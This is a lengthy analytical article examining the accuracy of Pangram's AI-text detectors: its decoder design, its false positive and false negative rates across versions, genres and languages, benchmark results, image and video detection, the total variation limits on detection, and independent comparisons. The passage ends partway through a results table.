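| Segment | The overall level of AI involvement in the window, in 15 steps |
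| Token | Whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated |
| Mixed authorship | Whether the window contains text of more than one origin |
| Humanizer | Whether the text is human, AI-generated, AI-edited or the work of a humanizer |

Humanizers are tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The humanizer head produces a separate warning and does not affect the main verdict.

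A decoder then combines the evidence from the first three heads and picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole document. In simplified form, it adds up how well each label fits each token and subtracts a penalty every time the label changes. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, and a single token in a human paragraph fits "AI-generated" better than "human" by 1 point. Labeling that token as AI would add 1 point and subtract 4, since the label has to change and change back, so the token stays labeled as human. If 40 tokens in a row each fit "AI-generated" better by 1 point, labeling them as AI adds 40 points and still subtracts only 4, so the decoder marks the passage as AI. A last step rounds the passage to whole sentences, with a minimum of about two.

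Pangram 4 replaces the two grades of assistance with a single label, "AI-assisted", for passages that look like human writing edited by an AI model. The edits can range from a light polish to a Grammarly-style rewrite. The decoder assigns whichever label fits best in its sequence instead of using a fixed score cutoff, so the boundary depends on the examples of edited text in the training data and on the surrounding passage.

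Pangram still gives each passage a score, which is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". A score of 0.5 could mean that the passage is certainly AI-assisted, or that it is equally likely to be purely human or purely AI writing. The difference matters a lot to the person who wrote it, so the label and the individual probabilities are more useful than the score.

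Pangram labels a whole document "human" if at least 90% of its characters are in human passages, "AI" if at least 80% are in AI-generated passages, and "mixed" otherwise. An essay that an AI model polished from start to finish is therefore "mixed", even though every passage has the same label. The rule also tolerates small errors, so a human text is still labeled "human" if the detector wrongly flags 8% of its characters.

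### Trading missed AI text for fewer false alarms

Pangram can mislabel fewer human texts as AI in two ways, but both make it miss more AI text. It can count errors on human texts more heavily during training, or it can require stronger evidence after training before labeling a text as AI.

Training works by reducing a penalty for wrong answers. Take a text that has a true chance *q* of being AI, and suppose that errors on human texts count *w* times as much as errors on AI texts. With the standard penalty, an output of *p* costs on average

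−*q* log *p* − *w*(1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q* / [*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)]. With equal weights, the output equals the true chance. With *w* = 10, a text that is 90% likely to be AI gets an output of 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, so a detector with a 50% threshold does not flag it. The output reaches 50% when the true chance is 10/11, the cutoff that Spero's ten-to-one weighting implies. In this idealized case, heavier weights in training have the same effect as a higher threshold.

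Version 3.1 uses both methods. Emi and colleagues weight the errors in training and then adjust the final scores against false positives. They say that this makes a false positive five times less likely than a false negative. It would be easy to read Spero's ten-to-one weighting, from December, as a doubling of caution since January, but the five is about how often errors happen and the ten is about how much they matter. Invented results for 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts show how the two can coexist:

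| Threshold | False alarms | Missed AI texts | Harm if both errors count equally | Harm if a false alarm counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 205 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Someone who cared equally about both errors would choose a threshold of 0.50. With Spero's weighting, the best threshold is 0.80, where misses are exactly five times as common as false alarms. A different detector with the same weighting could have almost any ratio of misses to false alarms. In the company's own tests, the ratio for Pangram 4 was about 80 to 1.

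Even for version 3.1, the ratio of five can only be an overall aim, because it doesn't hold for academic writing. The model card lists a false positive rate of 0.03% for that category and a false negative rate of 0.00%, but the ratio requires the false negative rate to be higher.

Pangram leans this way because repeated false accusations against students destroy trust, according to its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. The company has also promised never to release a version that catches more AI text by flagging more human writing. If it keeps that promise, it can't raise its catch rate just by lowering the threshold and must make the classifier better at telling the two apart. Customers who would rather catch more AI text can still apply their own lower cutoff to the passage scores.

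## What the company's own tests show

In Pangram's 2024 tests, its detector wrongly flagged 0.67% of human texts and missed 1.4% of AI texts, according to the company's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*. The company reports that Pangram 4, released in July 2026, wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about 1 in 24,000, and misses 0.3396% of AI texts.

*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) describes the company's tests on a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and 519,993 texts from 26 AI models. Pangram 4 wrongly flagged about 41 of the human texts and missed about 1,770 of the AI texts. Pangram 3 missed 1.9942% of the same AI texts, or about 10,370. Since both versions were tested on the same texts, this is good evidence that the new one catches more AI writing.

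The company reports that Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.009% on more than 780,000 human-written documents of at least 50 words. That is about twice version 4's rate, and chance can't explain the difference. At version 4's rate, 780,000 documents would produce about 32 false positives, give or take 11, but version 4.1 produced about 70.

Either the second set of texts was harder or the new version flags more human writing. If Pangram has kept its promise to human writers, the second set was harder. Running both versions on the same human documents would show whether the new one flags more of them.

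Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, which is 8.4 for the 70 false alarms, so the 95% range is roughly 54 to 87. That puts the false alarm rate between 0.007% and 0.011% for texts like those tested. Even the top of that range is close to the 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) that Pangram advertises.

A customer's texts may be nothing like those tested, though, and this matters much more than sampling error.

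### Results by genre, language and length

Masrour and colleagues' May 2026 model card for version 3.3 lists false positive rates for twelve kinds of human writing. Eight are shown below, with error counts calculated from the rounded rates.

| Human writing | False positive rate | Texts tested | Wrongly flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 0.49% | 12,769 | 63 |
| Academic writing put through Google Translate | 0.17% | 600 | 1 |
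| How-to articles, several languages | 0.04% | 166,194 | 66 |
| News, several languages | 0.03% | 100,199 | 30 |
| Academic writing in English | 0.02% | 62,971 | 13 |
| Recipes | 0.02% | 22,421 | 4 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.01% | 65,053 | 7 |
| Movie scripts | 0.00% | 9,989 | 0 |

With version 4.1, a magazine that checked 10,000 human-written poems could expect 49 false alarms, while a journal that checked 10,000 biomedical papers could expect one. That difference of about 49 times is much larger than the sampling error in the version's overall false alarm rate, which is less than a quarter of the rate in either direction.

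The overall rate also depends on the genres tested. Across all twelve, version 3.3 wrongly flagged about 187 of 474,000 texts, or 1 in 2,500. Without the poems and how-to articles, the rate would be about 1 in 5,000. Kharisma's figures imply a rate of about 1 in 1,700 for Pangram 3 on English web text, where it made 14 times as many false alarms as version 4. The advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore looks too low for version 3, although it is about right for 4.1.

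In March 2025, Pangram reported a rate of 0.23% for recipes and 0.05% for poems, and explained that both genres tend to be short, to lack complete sentences and to be relatively rare online. By version 3.3, the rate for recipes had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level and the rate for poems had risen about tenfold, leaving poems with the higher rate, though the company may have tested different recipes and poems.

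Comparisons with rivals have the same problem. In the same post, Pangram compared its false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays with the 0.51% that Turnitin reports for student work. For a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, that would mean 4 false alarms instead of about 500. But each company chose its own essays, and Pangram's rate on the academic texts in the version 3.3 card would mean 20 false alarms. That would still be far fewer than Turnitin's, if the essays are comparable. Pangram did test GPTZero on a smaller set of its own documents and measured a false positive rate of 2.01%, twice what GPTZero reports.

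Language mostly affects how much AI text the detector misses. Across 18 languages, Pangram 4 missed 1.24% of AI texts, according to Kharisma. The rate was 0.28% in Czech, 0.34% in English, 0.89% in Spanish, 1.78% in French, 3.17% in Persian and 5.32% in Urdu.

In Pangram's tests, false alarms were hardly more common in other languages than in English. Most languages had none, and Ukrainian had the highest rate, at 0.0361%, or about 1 in 2,800. The miss rates from these tests could be too low, however, since Pangram 4 missed 29% of the non-English AI texts used in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

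Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. Pangram 4 accepts texts of 50 words or more, but the company said in 2025 that its detector worked best on texts longer than a couple hundred words. Version 3.3 missed 0.00% of AI-generated academic writing and 0.23% of AI-generated creative writing, but 1.50% of a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different AI models. Many of those answers are short. They also respond to the users' own questions, which may make them more realistic than texts written to Pangram's prompts.

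Karo (2026), in *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, reports that Pangram labeled two excerpts from meeting transcripts, 65 and 52 words long, as 100% AI. People had spoken the words in technical product meetings. The excerpts were barely over the minimum length and unlike most of the writing in Pangram's tests. Transcription software sometimes tidies up what people say, which could have contributed. Two excerpts can't establish an error rate, but they show why someone checking transcripts shouldn't rely on a rate measured on essays or web pages.

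### Which verdicts count as errors

Pangram's detector has verdicts between "human" and "AI", so the false positive rate also depends on which of them count as mistakes. The Decoder reported that version 3.0 rated 99.84% of human essays as fully human and 0.14% as slightly AI-assisted, which leaves 0.02% with a stronger verdict. The false positive rate is 0.16%, or 1 in 625, if "slightly AI-assisted" counts as a mistake, and 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, if it doesn't.

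Both are reasonable definitions. A teacher who allows grammar checkers can ignore a verdict of slight assistance, but the same verdict could get a student in trouble in a class that bans AI completely. This is also true of "mixed" verdicts. Counting them as detections sharply raised Pangram's false positive rate on the pre-ChatGPT application essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026).

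Pangram also tested text that other software had altered. Version 4 caught 98.83% of AI texts rewritten by 13 commercial humanizers. It labeled 0.01% of students' own essays fully AI after Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini had polished them, down from 0.18% for version 3. The 0.01% doesn't include polished essays labeled AI-assisted.

### Results on public benchmarks

Benchmarks are shared test sets that anyone can run a detector on. Pangram doesn't choose the texts in them, but it still runs the tests itself.

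One of the largest is RAID, which combines human texts with AI texts, some of them altered to fool detectors. On a random sample of 66,855 texts, Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 had an accuracy of 99.26%, a false positive rate of 0.01% and a false negative rate of 0.93%. For these rates to be consistent, about 79% of the sample must be AI text, which leaves about 13,800 human texts. The detector wrongly flagged one or two of them. This is consistent with the advertised rate, but one more error would raise the measured false positive rate substantially.

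Smaller benchmarks give even less precise estimates of the error rate. Version 3.3 made no mistakes on 91 essays by non-native English speakers or on another set of 300 texts. But zero errors in *n* texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. For the 91 essays, that is 3.3%, more than 300 times the advertised rate. So the test makes it unlikely that Pangram wrongly flags a tenth of essays by non-native speakers, but it can't show that it flags them as rarely as everyone else's.

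Kharisma points out that Pangram 4 scored below its predecessor, Pangram 3, on every part of a benchmark called DetectRL. It also scored below a version of RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, that researchers had trained to detect AI text. On the part of DetectRL that covers several genres, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 99.75 and Pangram 4 had 96.93. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are right. RoBERTa may have had an advantage if its training examples came from the same benchmark. Pangram published the result itself, which makes its more favorable results a little easier to trust.

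Pangram reports that version 4 produced no false positives on 25,996 student essays from the public collection PERSUADE 2.0. Emily Bender is suspicious of this result because, she argues, perfect results usually mean something is wrong with the test, for instance that some test texts were also in the training data.

A perfect result isn't surprising here, though. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.0041% would wrongly flag about one essay in 25,996 on average, and would have a 34% chance of flagging none. At a rate of 0.009%, the chance of flagging none would still be about 10%.

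Her worry about the training data is harder to dismiss, because a detector trained on these essays, labeled "human", would do well on them even if it did poorly on new ones. Masrour and colleagues similarly warn that companies can easily train on benchmarks once they are public. There is no evidence that Pangram trained on PERSUADE.

Bender's demand for both error rates also applies to Pangram's case studies. The PERSUADE study covers only human essays, and another covers only texts from Google's Gemini models, so each can measure only one of the rates. The model card for version 3.3 gives both. According to Utomo, different parts of Pangram's website advertise accuracy of 99.98%, more than 99.9% and "over 99%".

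### The release-day result for GPT-6 Astra

Andreessen Horowitz says that Pangram was 99.6% accurate on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives that date as 3 September 2026, five weeks after the release of Pangram 4, so the detector can't have been trained on Astra's public output. If it recognized Astra's text anyway, it must have learned patterns that Astra shares with earlier models. This would be commercially valuable, because customers would still be protected when an AI company released a new model.

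The claim is plausible. In the case study that Bender criticizes, Pangram 4 caught 998 of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kharisma also reports that the company found no meaningful link between an AI model's age and how often Pangram 4 misses its writing. Pangram 4 missed Grok 4.3 most often, at 0.605% of texts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, at 0.130%.

Pangram's record with new models isn't perfect, however. On the day GPT-5 came out, Emi (2025) wrote in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that the company hadn't yet seen its detector fail on any language model. Nine months later, it had seen failures, and it released version 3.3 partly to catch the newest models. Version 3.3.2 missed 5.138% of Gemini texts, a rate that version 4 cut to 0.498%.

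The 99.6% figure comes without the details needed to judge it, most importantly the number of texts tested. One miss in 250 texts and 20 misses in 5,000 both give 99.6%. But the first result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.2%, while the second is compatible only with a rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

It is also unclear from the "accuracy" figure what share of Astra's texts the detector missed. The share is 0.4% if all the texts came from Astra, or 0.8% if half were human and the detector made no false alarms. The other missing details are the prompts, the length and language of the texts, and whether a "mixed" verdict counted as a success.

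Some of Pangram's earlier release-day tests were very small. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Pangram (2025) ran what it called a spot check, using the same 11 prompts it had used for GPT-4.5. A spot check is a sensible way to look for an obvious failure on the first day, but it can't support a figure like 99.6%. The rival company Originality.ai at least gives its sample size in *Is GPT-6 Content Detectable?*, for which it tested 1,000 English responses from Astra.

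### Images and video

Part of the new $50 million is for detecting AI images and video, where Pangram has a much shorter record. It released a preview of its image detector in July 2026 and the finished version, Pangram Image 1.0, in November. The detector estimates whether an image is AI-generated and produces a heatmap showing where the AI content is, so it can identify an AI picture inside a real photograph. A smaller and faster model, Pangram Image Flash 1.0, analyzes video frame by frame and can also handle real footage edited with AI.

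To test its image detector, Pangram took 100 real photos and had 12 image generators each make a close imitation of every photo. Kasahara reports 99.96% accuracy on the resulting set.

The figure fits a detector that got all 100 photos right and missed one of the 1,200 AI images, if Kasahara averaged the two success rates. It can't be the share of all 1,300 images classified correctly, because a single mistake would lower that to 99.92%.

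That would be an excellent result on AI images, but 100 photos are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. By the same rule as before, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, a picture editor who checked 1,000 real photos a week would see about 30 false alarms. Pangram also compared the detector with others on several academic image benchmarks, but it hasn't published a test on photographs comparable to its test on a million human texts.

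Social media platforms compress and shrink images, and people trying to fool a detector can add blur or noise. Kasahara says that Pangram trains its detector on images altered in these ways and found that it still performs well on them. The detector is less accurate on small images, so the preview version rejected anything below 512 by 512 pixels. Version 1.0 accepts images down to 256 by 256 but attaches a lower-confidence warning to results for images below the old limit.

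Pangram's best video result is on DF26, an academic test with real and AI-generated videos of people talking. Humans do barely better than chance on it. Flash scored 98.7%, 29 points ahead of the next best detector.

Pangram also compared Flash with commercial rivals on 129 real social media videos and 1,400 AI imitations from 14 video generators. Each generator got the first frame of a real video and a description of what happened next, so the imitations are the video equivalent of Pangram's synthetic mirrors for text. About 92% of the videos are AI-generated, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms. The false positive rate depends only on the 129 real videos, and even a perfect result on them would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

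### Mistakes that the tests can miss

A company's tests are good for comparing two versions of its product on the same texts. They are also fairly believable when the product does badly, as with poetry, Urdu and DetectRL. They are much less reliable for predicting how well the product will work for a particular customer, even if the company is honest, because it may not know what is unusual about its test texts.

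This happened to Pangram when it first trained on Wikipedia articles. The new detector did very well on thousands of articles set aside for testing, then badly on a smaller set its staff had collected by hand. Pangram traced the problem to the pronunciation guides that follow some names. A quirk in the downloaded data had garbled these guides in the human articles, and the detector had learned to treat the garbling as a sign of human writing. The set-aside articles had the same quirk, so testing on more of them would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

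The company now tests each version on three kinds of human text: large sets with up to 10 million examples, sets of about 1,000 that its staff have read, and small sets of difficult cases, including earlier false alarms. It also blocks the release of any version that flags the Declaration of Independence or Pangram's own blog as AI-written. The sets that staff have read protect against problems like the one with Wikipedia, but a thousand texts are too few to measure a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Measuring that requires the large sets, which nobody can read in full.

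The large sets also date from before ChatGPT, since that is the easiest way to be sure people wrote the texts. But people now read a lot of AI writing and may pick up its habits. If they do, a detector's false positive rate on new writing could be higher than the published rate, which comes from older texts.

Pangram's bounty for confirmed false positives is a partial remedy. It encourages outsiders to try kinds of writing the company hasn't thought of, and each confirmed case can go into the set of difficult examples. The bounty can't produce an error rate, because nobody knows how many texts people tried. *Scanning for Pangram errors* ran more than two million words through the detector, while others may test only a page.

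Human authorship is also easiest to confirm for writing that predates ChatGPT, such as an essay published in 2015, but Pangram needs those confirmations least because it already tests on plenty of old writing. Someone who wrote an essay last week has to convince the company with drafts or a version history, and many people with a genuine complaint won't have kept either.

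## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

AI models learn to write from human text, so it seems natural that their writing will get harder to tell from ours. If detection eventually becomes impossible, Pangram's investors have funded a product that will stop working. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection is a "transient phenomenon" that lasts only until the models get close enough to human writing. Tewari (2025), a professor of statistics, also doubts that detectors will gain a lasting advantage, because AI models and evasion techniques both keep improving.

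This pessimism and the optimistic reply are each based on a theorem. Both theorems depend on a measure of how much two kinds of writing differ.

### Total variation distance

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats human writing and AI writing as two lotteries in which every possible text has some probability of being drawn. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two lotteries' probabilities for the same set of texts. It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

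Suppose only four essays were possible:

| Essay | Probability if a person writes | Probability if an AI model writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

The difference is largest for the set of C and D. The AI model writes one of them 70% of the time and the person does 30% of the time, so TV is 0.4. Adding B would raise those figures to 90% and 60%, reducing the difference to 0.3.

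TV limits every detector, and the proof is short:

1. At any given threshold, a detector flags a certain set of texts and passes the rest.
2. The share of AI text it catches is the probability that the AI lottery gives to that set. Its false positive rate is the probability that the human lottery gives to the same set.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference in probability for a single set of texts, and TV is the largest such difference.

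The share of AI text a detector catches minus its false positive rate therefore can't exceed TV. In the example, a detector that flags C and D catches 70% of AI essays and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. That difference of 0.4 is the largest any detector could achieve in this example.

A detector that has to avoid false alarms may fall short of the limit. Flagging only type D essays catches 40% of AI essays and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, a gap of 0.3. A detector with a false positive rate below 10% can't flag all the essays of any one type.

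Pangram 4 caught 99.6604% of AI texts in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that, sampling error aside, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts in that test was at least 0.9965, which leaves very little overlap. But TV includes every difference between two collections, even accidental ones. The garbled pronunciation guides that once caused errors in Pangram's detector would have raised TV, though they had nothing to do with who wrote the articles.

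Perfect detection would require a TV of exactly 1, meaning that an AI model could never produce any text that a person might write. Nobody should expect that of ordinary prose, so *Uncertainty in Authorship* is right that perfect detection is impossible. This shouldn't worry investors much, because a TV of 0.9965 still allows for a very good detector.

### The limit on the detection curve

A detector's results change with its threshold, so researchers often summarize its performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC. This is the area under the curve that plots the share of AI text caught against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

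Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

area ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This follows from the previous limit. The share caught can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, which cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot. The triangle's two short sides are each 1 − TV long, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square's area of 1 gives the formula.

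For a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a TV of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

| TV | Largest possible area | Most AI text a detector can catch at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 10.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 50.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 90.01% |
| 0.9965 | 0.99999 | 99.66% |

The area under the ROC curve can make a detector look better than it is. With a total variation distance of 0.9, the area can be as high as 0.995, but a detector with a false positive rate as low as Pangram's must still miss almost a tenth of AI texts.

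Glickenhaus and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.9916 for Pangram 4, which doesn't fit the error rates they report beside it. The true positive rate is already 99.66% at a false positive rate of 0.0041%. Since the curve can't fall as the false positive rate rises, the area under it must be at least 0.9965. The lower figure must come from other texts or from another way of scoring them.

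The theorem holds for any two sources of text and any detector that has to judge a single text from one of them. The prediction that detection will fail also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as AI models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this, and that measuring TV on real text is extremely difficult.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens, and the larger networks imitated them more closely. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. There are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. The estimated TV was lower for larger models. But this grouping discards most of the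 information a detector could use, so the true TV could be much larger than these estimates and may not shrink at the same rate.

### How small differences add up

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit but reply that the total variation distance (TV) depends on how much text the detector sees.

Suppose an AI model chooses "however" over "but" 55% of the time, and people do so 45% of the time. For one such choice, TV is only 0.1, and a detector can do little better than guess. Over 100 independent choices, the AI model uses "however" about 55 times and a person about 45 times, give or take 5. A detector with a threshold of 50 misclassifies about 16% of each group. Over 1,000 choices, the averages are 550 and 450, give or take 16, and the error falls to about 0.07%. Raising the threshold to 509 would cut the false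 positive rate to about 1 in 10,000 while still catching 99.6% of AI texts.

The number of choices needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if TV were a tenth as large, the detector would need a hundred times as many. But for any TV above zero, some amount of text is enough, so detection is impossible in principle only if the two sources are identical.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on human passages and GPT-2's imitations of them. A simple classifier's area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the experiment illustrates the principle but doesn't show how much text detection would require today.

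The theorem assumes that all the samples come from the same source, that they are independent, and that the detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce them. Pangram has to estimate those probabilities from examples. Choices within an essay aren't independent, since a writer who starts out formal usually stays formal. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for dependent samples, but it requires more samples. If the choices in the example came in blocks of ten, with every choice in a block the same, 1,000 choices would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the error would return to 16%.

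A detector also needs more text when AI writing is partly human-like. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the evidence grows in proportion to (1 − *α*)², where *α* is the human-like share. If half of an AI text is human-like, a detector needs four times as much text for the same guarantee.

The two theorems are compatible because one limits what a detector can do with a given amount of text, and the other describes how that limit rises with more text. Which matters more depends on how much text the customer has. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account with many posts, and a platform like Substack could likewise pool a writer's posts, as long as the writer used AI for all of them or none. A teacher with one 500-word essay has no more text to add, so the first theorem matters more.

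### Averages and individual writers

Both theorems treat human writing as a single probability distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that a university judges one student at a time, usually without knowing how that student writes. Some students may write much more like an AI model than others.

In an extreme case, an AI model might write exactly like one person in 10,000 and like nobody else. A detector that flagged that style every time would catch all of the model's text. Its false positive rate would be only 1 in 10,000 if everyone wrote equally often, but it would flag everything that one person wrote.

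Garland's own example is less extreme. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI model that TV between each of them and the model is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of the model's essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' essays, which is 7.5% of all human essays. If the university instead required a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of the model's essays.

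Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and the theorem doesn't establish how many such students exist. But a detector's error rates limit how many there can be. If a detector catches 99% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human ones, at most about 1 student in 9,400 can write that much like the AI model. So if Pangram's figures hold for student essays, very few students are in this position. Those few would be in serious trouble, because a teacher might take a second or third flag as confirmation when it only reflects the same writing style.

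### Resemblance, history and authorship

Schnell distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse: judging whether a text resembles AI writing, inferring how someone produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it.

A text can come partly from a person and partly from an AI model in many ways. This makes resemblance to human or AI writing weaker evidence of how a text was produced, even when the total variation distance (TV) between the two is large. One student writes an essay and has a model fix the grammar. Another takes an outline from the model and writes every sentence. A third gets a full draft from the model and rewrites it paragraph by paragraph. If two of these students ended up with the same words, no detector could tell their essays apart, even with unlimited computing power.

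For Schnell's own paper, for example, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and wrote parts of early drafts, while Schnell chose the problem, corrected the errors and rewrote most of the sections. We know this because Schnell kept track and disclosed it. A verdict of "human" or "AI" would leave out most of this history, and even a correct verdict of "mixed" wouldn't show who had the ideas.

Certifying authorship is even harder. If a student hands in an essay that an older sister wrote, Pangram's detector could correctly label it human-written even though the student is cheating.

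Still, a single finished text can reveal who or what wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2, also from Anthropic, identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Fable 5.2 could also usually tell whether a person or an AI model had supplied a text's ideas, separately from who wrote the sentences.

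This makes it hard to defend doubting stylistic evidence just because others do, but it doesn't certify who wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it labeled as unfamiliar, a group that would presumably include most students. And a text that sounds exactly like a well-known columnist may be the columnist's own work or the output of an AI model asked to imitate the columnist.

Schnell proposes collecting better evidence. A teacher can ask why the student chose an example, then change an assumption and see whether the student can adapt the argument. The teacher can base each question on the student's last answer, which isn't possible with a finished essay. Drafts, notes and supervised writing also help, though students can fake some of these. Oral exams have a different problem, since students may do badly because they are nervous.

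### How large the distance is for current models

Nobody knows TV for current AI models, and tests of detectors can only set a lower bound on it. As Garland points out, a detector's poor results don't prove that TV is small, because a better detector might find differences it missed.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that version 3.2 of Pangram's detector rated 66% of scientific abstracts by GPT-5.4 as fully human, while classifying all 100 human abstracts correctly. On its own, this result shows only that TV was at least about 0.34 for these texts. Two months later, version 3.3.2 did much better on GPT-5.4's abstracts, so the model's writing had probably been distinctive all along and version 3.2 had missed the differences.

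The total variation distance (TV) also depends on what people ask AI models to write. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's detector missed 10.1% of AI passages that imitated particular authors, so that result can't establish a TV above about 0.90. The high figure from Pangram's own test doesn't apply to text like this.

Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) rejects the idea that detection depends on a shrinking statistical distance between human and AI text. It argues that even the best AI model is a single author with recognizable habits, partly because companies train these models to be helpful, clear and readable. It adds that a writer may make hundreds of thousands of decisions in 150 words. That number is hard to take seriously as a measure of evidence, because the detector sees only the 150 words.

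The point about habits is better, but it is a reason to expect total variation (TV) to stay large, not a reason to think TV is the wrong measure. It is plausible for an AI assistant answering ordinary requests, since AI companies have more reason to make their models useful than to make them write like a random person. It is less convincing when a user wants to avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues note that someone could train a model to mimic a particular group of people, and such a model might have few of the usual habits.

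The theorems can't settle this disagreement. They show how well a detector could do at a given TV, but not how large TV is for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or whether it will shrink with the next models. Finding that out requires running detectors on text from the models people use.

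## Independent tests on wholly human and wholly AI text

People outside Pangram have tested AI detectors since 2023, and the early results were poor. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

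Critics still cite this result as evidence that detectors fail students today, as Goldbach (2026) does in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. But the detectors tested are more than three years old, and Pangram's wasn't one of them. Most detectors of that generation relied on perplexity. A trained classifier won't necessarily make the same mistake, although it might if its training data included few essays by language learners.

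The evidence on how Pangram treats such writers is reassuring but limited. The 91 essays on which version 3.3 made no mistakes were presumably the same ones, so Pangram may have trained on them. The company's error-free result on PERSUADE 2.0 is somewhat stronger evidence, because some of the students in that collection were still learning English.

The lawyer and writer Timi Olagunju argued that detectors are biased against African writers because these writers learn to write careful, grammatically correct English. In an informal test, a blogger called Cremieux then ran 150 articles from the *Pan African Review*, all from before 2024, through Pangram. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that none were flagged as AI. If Olagunju were right about Pangram, it should have flagged at least a few. But people who write for a magazine may have used English all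 their lives, so the test is weak evidence about how Pangram treats students who have been learning English for only two years.

Detectors also vary widely in accuracy. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, tried several on human writing. Some got every text right and others got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A general claim that AI detectors work, or that they don't, is therefore hard to assess without knowing which detector it refers to. The Guild warns against basing any decision on a detector alone, even a good one.

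### The Chicago comparison

The best independent test comes from two economists at the University of Chicago, Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* compares three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and a free one based on RoBERTa.

They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at about the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

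Detectors are hard to compare fairly because a score of 0.5 from one company doesn't mean the same as a 0.5 from another. Originality.ai scored nearly every novel excerpt by Claude Opus 4 higher than nearly every human one, but it gave many of the AI excerpts low scores, and the best threshold for novels was about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed many of the AI excerpts and seemed bad at novels.

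Jabarian and Imas therefore looked for the threshold that gave each detector, in each genre, the largest gap between the share of AI text it caught and its false positive rate. The table shows the results, with the misses averaged over the four AI models.

| Genre | Average words (human texts) | Pangram: wrongly flagged / missed | Originality.ai: wrongly flagged / missed | GPTZero: wrongly flagged / missed |
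|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% / 0.38% | 1.70% / 0.95% | 2.38% / 3.25% |
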